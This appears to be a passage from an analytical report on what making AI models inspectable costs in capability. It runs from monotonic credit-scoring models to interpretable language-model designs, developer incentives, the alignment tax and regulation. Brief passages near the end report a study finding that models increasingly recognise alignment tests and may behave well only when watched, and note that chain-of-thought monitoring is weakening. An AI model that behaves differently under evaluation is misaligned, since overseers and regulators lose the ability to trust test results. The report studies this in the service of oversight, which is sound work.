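The constraint did not reduce the neural network's gain, but it cut XGBoost's by about a quarter. A lender that chose NeuroDecision over the best opaque model would give up more than 40% of the possible improvement. Equifax reports that NeuroDecision reduced the share of applicants refused by 25% at a level of risk the bank accepted. If a 2% improvement can change that many decisions, the remaining 1.5 points may matter too.

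### Independent tests

The independent evidence mostly concerns boosted trees, where the training program rejects any split that would break the required direction. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025) compares boosted trees trained with and without this constraint on five public datasets, using three training programs and the same training and test examples each time. The table gives averages over the three programs. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so higher is worse.

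| Dataset | Training examples | Inputs constrained | Loss of AUC | Rise in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Taiwan credit cards | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Polish bankruptcies | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | 12.9% |
| German credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 0.9% |

The constraint barely reduced performance on the large consumer-loan datasets. On the Polish data, which cover companies, it made the ranking only slightly worse but the predicted probabilities much worse, and lenders use those probabilities to set prices and capital reserves. Koklev associates larger drops in performance with small datasets and many constraints, though five datasets are too few to separate the two effects. The German dataset is the smallest and shows little drop, but its test set has only 300 people,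 so the estimate is very uncertain.

Koklev's results give limited support to Equifax's claim that constraints help on later loans. Only the Lending Club test used later loans, and constraints didn't improve the ranking there. *Constrained machine learning models for credit default prediction* (2025), by Alonso-Robisco, Carbo and colleagues, also used Lending Club data and found that a constrained XGBoost model did worse than an unconstrained one. The constraints pulled all the risk estimates towards the average, and lowered them more for people who later defaulted than for people who repaid.

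*Monotonic Neural Additive Models* (2022) reports that a constrained design was as accurate as ordinary neural networks at credit scoring. The design gives inputs their own small networks and adds up the results, so it is easier to interpret than NeuroDecision.

### Explaining an unconstrained model instead

Zest AI, which sells credit models to lenders, argues in *Model Explainability* (2025) that choosing a more interpretable model "almost always means giving up significant accuracy", and that the lost accuracy leads lenders to refuse people who would have repaid. Instead of designing models to be interpretable, the company explains finished models using Shapley values, a method from game theory.

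A Shapley value divides a difference in score among the inputs. Applicant A in the example scores 250 points below the maximum. Starting from a perfect applicant, changing the payment record to A's lowers the score by 150, and then changing unused credit to A's lowers it by another 100. In the opposite order, changing unused credit lowers the score by 160 and changing the payment record lowers it by 90. Averaging the two orders assigns 120 points to the payment record and 130 to unused credit, which add up to 250.

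This calculation uses the scoring model itself, so it avoids one weakness of post-hoc methods that train a second model, which is that the second model's reasons can differ from the first's. McBurnett and colleagues demonstrated this by building a logistic regression with the same inputs as a NeuroDecision model. For 95% of consumers, the two models gave different reasons or ordered them differently. But they apparently trained the regression to predict default rather than to imitate the network, so some disagreement was inevitable.

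Their objection to Shapley values is stronger. If a model gives higher scores to people who owe more, an accurate explanation will report a bad rule. For one applicant, an unconstrained network's top reason was the balance on instalment loans, even though a higher balance would have raised the applicant's score. A notice giving that reason might well satisfy the CFPB's comment, since a lender needn't say how a factor affected the score, but it would mislead an applicant who tried to act on it.

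### Rudin's argument and the Rashomon set

In 2019 Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, urged developers to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions from the start, instead of trying to explain opaque ones. She argues that making a model interpretable usually doesn't make it less accurate on tabular data, where each column already has a meaning, such as income or age.

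In *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (Scallan, 2026), Rudin says that data on loans, criminal risk and many healthcare problems are too noisy to support complicated models. Two people with identical credit records may behave differently because one later loses a job. No model can predict this from the records, so extra complexity does little to improve predictions. Rudin and her collaborators have proved, under conditions she calls "very general", that simple models perform as well as complex ones when the data are noisy.

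The argument relies on the Rashomon set, named after a Japanese film, which is the set of models that fit a dataset about equally well. Formally, it contains every model f in some family for which

loss(f) ≤ lowest loss in the family + ε

where ε is a small tolerance. Noise makes good models hard to tell apart. Suppose two models disagree about 100 of 1,000 test applicants. Chance alone would typically shift the gap in their accuracy by about one percentage point, so a test this small can't reliably identify the better one if they are that close. Rudin's point is that a large set of good models will often include a simple one, or one that meets a constraint such as monotonicity or fairness.

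The best-known test of Rudin's view came in 2018, when FICO, the company behind the most familiar US credit score, held a competition with Google and several universities. Entrants received about 10,000 anonymized applications for credit secured on a home and were supposed to build a complicated model to predict who would repay, then explain it. Her team instead submitted a readable model that sorted the inputs into ten groups, scored each group and combined the scores into a final risk estimate. Its accuracy was within about one percentage point of the best opaque models, and FICO gave the team a special award.

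This is one fairly small dataset, and other results suggest a small but real trade-off. Koklev cites a 2015 comparison of 41 methods on eight credit datasets, where combinations of many models ranked borrowers better than traditional techniques did. XGBoost also beat logistic regression on Sabadell's loans. Neither result proves that every readable model would have done worse, since Rudin's methods are more flexible than plain regression. Still, a large lender might reasonably pay for an improvement that a small test couldn't detect.

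The Rashomon set also complicates the duty to give reasons. An input that matters in one good model may hardly matter in another, so two lenders with equally accurate models could give the same applicant different reasons. Each lender's reasons would be faithful to its own model, but they would not necessarily identify what makes the applicant risky.

Rudin's argument applies less well to images and language than to credit records, for two reasons. A single pixel doesn't mean something by itself the way an overdue amount does, so someone has to define or discover the concepts a readable model uses. Images and language also contain far more for a complex model to learn. A clear photograph of a bird is usually enough to identify its species, while a loan application leaves repayment uncertain. Text is partly unpredictable, but language models keep improving as developers add compute, so their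 data evidently support much more complexity. Rudin's laboratory also works on cancer detection and AI-generated music, so she doesn't confine readable models to tables, but her argument from noise is much weaker in those areas.

### Why lenders adopted the constraint

*Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (2026) calls boosted trees with monotonicity constraints the "de facto standard" in credit modelling. It also cites a benchmark in which neural networks did no better than boosted trees on standard credit data. Even so, Equifax uses neural networks, and FICO's *Trusted AI* describes training them under similar constraints.

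The legal duty created demand for models that give reasons, but it doesn't explain the choice of design. According to FinRegLab's *Explainability and Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), lenders that use machine learning often rely on separate explanation tools, as Zest AI recommends. Constraints on the direction in which each input can move the score became an attractive alternative partly because they are easy to add. Popular programs for boosted trees have them built in, so a developer only has to list the inputs and their directions.

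The lender buying the model also needs what the constraint provides. It must send a notice to every applicant it refuses, so a score with ranked reasons is worth more to it than a score alone. Its staff and regulators can check that the model never rewards missed payments, and applicants who reduce their debts won't lose points for doing so. The lender bears the loss if the constraint makes its predictions worse, but it also gets much of the benefit.

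## When developers accept the cost and when they skip it

Credit-scoring companies build constrained networks because lenders need what the constraint provides. Few customers of large language models demand anything similar, and no leading developer is known to have trained its main model to have readable internals. The nine cases give some reason to doubt that the obvious explanation, the loss of capability, is the only one.

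| Case | What an inspector gets | Measured cost | Largest scale tried | Who pays | Who benefits | In use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan chains | Every stored bit in a chip | About 4–17% more area, up to 13% off the clock rate | Whole commercial chips | Chipmaker | Chipmaker, buyers | Standard |
| Provable image classifiers | Proof that small pixel changes don't alter the label | About 6–33 points of accuracy | Photographs of 32 by 32 pixels | Developer, users | People exposed to attacks | Research |
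| Concept bottlenecks for images | Named concept scores | Mostly 0–12 points of accuracy, plus labels | Photographs in 365 categories | Developer | Experts who check answers | Mostly research |
| Steerling-8B | Concepts behind the final scores | Small and fixed, its developers say, but untested at full size | 8 billion parameters | Guide Labs | Users who need explanations | Released |
| Few active neurons (ParityTransformer) | Features entering each feed-forward block | About 8 times the compute | 1.3 billion parameters | Developer | Researchers | Research |
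| Sparse weights | Complete circuits for simple tasks | 100 to 1,000 times the compute | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | OpenAI | Researchers | Research |
| Modules for chosen subjects | Knowledge that a developer can switch off | 1.06 to 1.14 times the compute | 5 billion parameters | Developer | People at risk from misuse | Research |
| Readable reasoning | Written steps | Extra computation per answer, with no general figure | Leading commercial models | Developer, users | Developer, users, the public | Standard, but less informative than it was |
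| Credit scoring | The direction in which each input moves the score | 0.1–2.4% of AUC in boosted trees | 829,347 training loans | Lender | Lender, applicants | Standard |

Developers give up chip area, points of accuracy or training compute to make networks inspectable, and these losses can't be ranked on a single scale because they have no common unit. A compute multiple is a workable measure for most of the language models, but a poor one for provable classifiers, because a bigger network is harder to prove robust. The benefits also differ. A developer who uses 6% more compute to train removable modules can switch off a model's knowledge of virology, but still can't interpret any individual neuron. Sparse weights require at least 100 times as much compute, and let a developer diagram how a small model closes a quotation.

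Scan chains, readable reasoning and constrained credit models are in routine use, and in each case whoever accepts the drawbacks also gets much of the benefit. Most other approaches mainly benefit researchers or the public.

### Turning a compute multiple into a delay

Suppose a design needs eight times as much compute as an ordinary one. A developer unwilling to spend eight times as much can wait until better chips, bigger budgets and better training methods make up the difference. The relevant quantity is effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If effective compute grows by a factor G every year, then

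delay in years = log(compute multiple) / log(G)

At tenfold growth a year, a multiple of 8 means a delay of about 11 months, and a multiple of 1,000 means a delay of three years.

Growth is probably faster than that. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reported in November 2026 that the compute used to train frontier language models had grown fivefold a year since 2020. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho guesses that better algorithms and data also cut the compute needed for a given capability about tenfold each year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Multiplying the two rates gives about 50-fold annual growth in effective compute, with a range of 10 to 250 across Ho's interval.

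| Design | Compute multiple | Delay at 10× a year | Delay at 50× a year | Delay at 250× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removable modules | 1.06 | 9 days | 5 days | 4 days |
| Dual-Stream Transformer, recommended version | about 3 | 6 months | 3 months | 2 months |
| ParityTransformer | about 8 | 11 months | 6 months | 5 months |
| Sparse weights, lower estimate | 100 | 2 years | 14 months | 10 months |
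| Sparse weights, upper estimate | 1,000 | 3 years | 21 months | 15 months |

These delays account only for training. A model with sparse weights also costs far more to run, so its developer would pay more for every answer.

The calculation assumes that an inspectable design benefits from new software as much as an ordinary one does. Ho thinks most software progress may come from better data, which should help both. But some gains are specific to one architecture and grow with scale. In experiments Ho describes, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older kind of language network, at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Anyone who had measured only at the smaller scale would have badly underestimated how far behind the LSTM would fall. All the multiples in the table come from models much smaller than today's leading ones, so they could be too low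 for the same reason. They could also be too high, since the ParityTransformer's multiple was lower in the larger of its two sizes.

A gap in loss gives another way to estimate the delay. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses OpenAI's figures for how well its models predict the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. An inspectable model with a loss 0.02 higher would have been 11 months behind at the old rate, but about seven weeks behind at the new one. These rates apply to one company and one kind of text, so they can't be combined with the losses of the experimental models in earlier sections.

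### What a delay means in a race

Whether six months matters depends on how close the competitors are. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gives scores from September 2026 on an index that combines many benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 162. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, OpenAI's two-point lead over Anthropic equalled about seven weeks of progress.

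If effective compute grows 50-fold a year, needing 8 times the compute would have lowered Astra's score by about seven points, to around 159, which is below the model it replaced. Needing about 1.7 times the compute would have erased its lead over Anthropic, or about 1.4 times if effective compute grows only tenfold a year. The conversion is rough because the index doesn't depend on compute alone. But it suggests that a leading company would find even a doubling of compute hard to accept, while the five days for removable modules would make almost no difference.

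For a company in this position, faster progress shortens the delay but leaves the capability gap at any moment about the same, because competitors also gain more in each month. A buyer that isn't competing on capability has less to lose. A hospital that chose an inspectable model with a six-month delay would have roughly the capability of the best ordinary models from six months earlier, which may be enough for its purposes.

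### What developers say

In the clearest statement from a leading developer, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI wrote that models with sparse weights are "extremely expensive to train and deploy", and that OpenAI is therefore unlikely ever to train its frontier models this way. OpenAI called the method a promising complement to post-hoc work on dense networks.

Developers have a convincing reason to reject a design that needs at least 100 times as much compute. That reason doesn't explain why they haven't adopted designs that need less, and OpenAI's statement doesn't mention those designs. Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not seem to have said publicly why they don't train their leading models to be inspectable.

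OpenAI has been more open about relying instead on chain-of-thought monitoring, which Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, describes as the company's main bet for checking whether its alignment methods work. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, it hid the raw reasoning from users. Pachocki says it did this mainly to avoid pressure to train the reasoning to look acceptable, since such training could teach a model to leave things out, and secondarily to make the model harder to copy.

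OpenAI therefore gave up a feature that users might have liked and a direct way of training the model's behaviour, in order to keep the reasoning informative. But this approach is becoming less effective. Pachocki writes that models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and OpenAI often has to supervise those messages. The company is now working on monitors that combine the written reasoning with activations from inside the network. It could add these monitors to an existing model without redesigning it.

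The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI also held talks with the interpretability startup Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership. A lack of interest in understanding models is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

There is little evidence about the wider field. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) reports that interpretability methods in general are rarely adopted, especially when simpler alternatives exist, and that most of them need access to weights and activations, which outsiders can't get for proprietary models. Lack of access can't explain the choices of companies that own the models. No published survey or study seems to have asked developers whether capability cost is why they don't build inspectable models, so indirect evidence is the only basis for judging how much each explanation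 matters.

### Explanations other than cost

Developers may think post-hoc tools are good enough. Zhang and colleagues collected more than 200 papers on locating the parts of a language model behind a behaviour and changing them. Barez and colleagues doubt that current methods can deal with the most serious failures, such as a model that behaves well only when its inputs suggest that someone is watching. But a company can find a tool useful for fixing ordinary faults without believing that it gives a complete or faithful account of the model. If post-hoc tools meet most of a company's everyday needs, spending eight times as much for a better view inside the model will not seem worthwhile.

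Developers may also be waiting for a design that works at scale. Steerling-8B is the largest model in the table with a purpose-built readable layer, and nobody has trained an equivalent model without that layer for comparison. SoLU, an activation function that Anthropic tested in models of up to 50 billion parameters, barely reduced capability, but some features were still hidden. Training a company's most expensive model with a design tested only on much smaller ones would be a considerable risk.

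That risk explains why companies don't use these designs in their main products, but not the lack of medium-sized tests. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Publications* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in a single quarter. A thousandth of that, about $10 million, is more than 15,000 times what it cost to train the larger ParityTransformer, so the leading companies could easily pay for such tests. They may have run them privately. If they haven't, the people who allocate the chips probably expect more from other experiments.

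Weak demand from buyers may help explain why a developer would skip inspectability. A company choosing a coding assistant can compare prices and test scores in an afternoon, but it can't easily tell whether an explanation is faithful, and an unfaithful one may look just as convincing. Lenders want models that give reasons, largely because the law requires lenders to give them, but most chatbot users have no such duty.

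The remaining explanation is that the harm from an opaque model may fall on people who neither built it nor bought it. Removable modules offer a partial test of this explanation, because their main benefit is to make misuse harder, which mostly protects outsiders. They need very little extra compute, so if compute were the only obstacle, they should be among the first designs to spread. No leading developer is known to use them. However, the method is new and untested in the largest models, so companies could have good technical reasons to wait.

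Cost alone is enough to explain why nobody builds a leading model with sparse weights, and an eightfold cost would probably also deter developers. The lack of evidence at scale seems to better explain why they skip the lowest-cost designs. That evidence is missing partly because the companies best able to produce it gain little from doing so.

### The alignment tax

AI safety researchers use "alignment tax" to mean the performance, time or money a developer gives up to make a system behave as people intend, compared with building the most capable system available. Capability lost by making a design inspectable is part of this tax if the developer needs that design to make its system safe. A method with no tax should spread without outside pressure, but one with a high tax will spread only if someone reduces the tax or makes developers accept it.

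The history of alignment research fits this idea. Pachocki notes that its concrete advances have been closely tied to general progress in AI. His examples are training on human ratings, which was essential to the first AI assistants, and chain-of-thought monitoring, which became possible through work on reasoning models. Developers had strong commercial reasons to do the underlying work in both cases, so these examples provide little evidence about what they would do if a safety method made their products worse.

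A method can also lose its commercial advantage. If reasoning in hidden vectors became clearly better, a developer that kept written reasoning would start giving up capability, even though its own method hadn't changed.

Madsen and colleagues dispute that interpretability has to reduce capability. They argue that their results make an interpretable frontier model feasible, including one that acts on a user's behalf and whose every action people can audit. This goes well beyond their evidence, because Steerling's module exposes only the final step of its computation. But they are right that the loss of capability depends on the design and that research can reduce it.

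The word "tax" is also misleading because an ordinary tax applies to every company in a market, so paying it doesn't put one company behind the others. A developer that voluntarily gives up some capability can fall behind competitors that don't. A legal requirement could put all the developers it covers in the same position.

### What the law requires

Laws on general-purpose AI mostly require documents, tests and reports. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation. Developers of models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk must also evaluate those models, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice describes ways to meet these duties. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to explain how they manage the most severe risks and to report safety incidents. The main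 provisions of these laws don't require developers to build a particular kind of network or to make its internal parts readable.

The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring inspectable models for uses it classes as high-risk, including credit scoring. Organizations that use these systems must be able to interpret the output. But this requirement still concerns only the output, so a developer may be able to meet it with a separate explanation tool, like those many US lenders use.

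Rules that rely on tests also share the weaknesses of those tests. METR's *Notes*, a collection of research updates from an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes a November 2026 study by Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor. They used AI agents to examine 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of capability, and found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart. The models often notice that the setting looks fake or that a task is a trap. A model that recognizes an alignment test might behave well only for the test, and a regulator looking at the results could not easily tell.

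Evidence from inside the model would be more valuable in that situation. But regulators couldn't replace the tests with one of the designs in the table, because none of those designs can yet show whether a large model would behave differently when nobody is testing it.

### Changing the incentives

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes that AI companies use pretraining loss to help coordinate the pace of development. As Kaplan (2026) summarizes the plan in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, each company would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a certain milestone. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's loss curve, but he sees drawbacks in basing a limit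 on loss.

Such limits could greatly change the delay calculation. A company waiting at a limit would still gain effective compute. At 50-fold growth, after about six months it could use a design with a multiple of 8 to train a new model with the same loss as its old one. It wouldn't fall behind if its competitors were waiting too. If the new design helped the company reach the milestone, switching to it would be faster than keeping the old design.

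The plan's limit on pretraining loss wouldn't stop a company from making its model more capable through reinforcement learning, because pretraining loss doesn't measure those gains. The milestone is even harder to define, because researchers don't agree on how to measure understanding. Some image classifiers with concept bottlenecks stayed accurate when researchers replaced their concepts with random strings of letters. If a milestone only required an accurate model with named concepts, a company could meet it with a meaningless explanation.

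A voluntary limit also gives an advantage to any company that ignores it. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki calls for widely mandated safety bars that developers would have to clear before continuing, with enforcement by independent auditors, government agencies or international bodies. He acknowledges a serious counterargument that society may need more capable models quickly to defend itself against dangerous AI, for example by securing computer systems. On that view, a six-month delay would reduce safety as well as profit.

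Lawmakers who wanted to mandate inspectability could require either a design or a result. Requiring a design would commit the whole industry to one that nobody has tested at scale, and could stop developers from adopting a better one. US credit law takes the second approach, which leaves the method open. It requires lenders to give specific reasons when they deny credit, and this created a market for models that supply them. It also allowed lenders to keep opaque models and explain them afterwards, so a similar rule for language models might mainly increase demand for post-hoc tools.

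Preserving readable reasoning is easier for developers because their models already produce it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) recommends developing measures of monitorability and using them in decisions about training and deployment. A company could then reject a change that made its model slightly better but much harder to monitor. Competition might still push the company to accept such a change, and *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that rules may be necessary to prevent a race to the bottom.

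Outsiders can't check whether companies keep such commitments unless the companies publish more about their models. Redwood Research proposes that companies report how much computation can happen without readable text. This would make checking easier, but it would also reveal something about their architectures. Pachocki admits that publishing OpenAI's loss figures helps competitors judge where the company stands, but says the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed that concern. Companies may be less willing to disclose a design that gives them an advantage.
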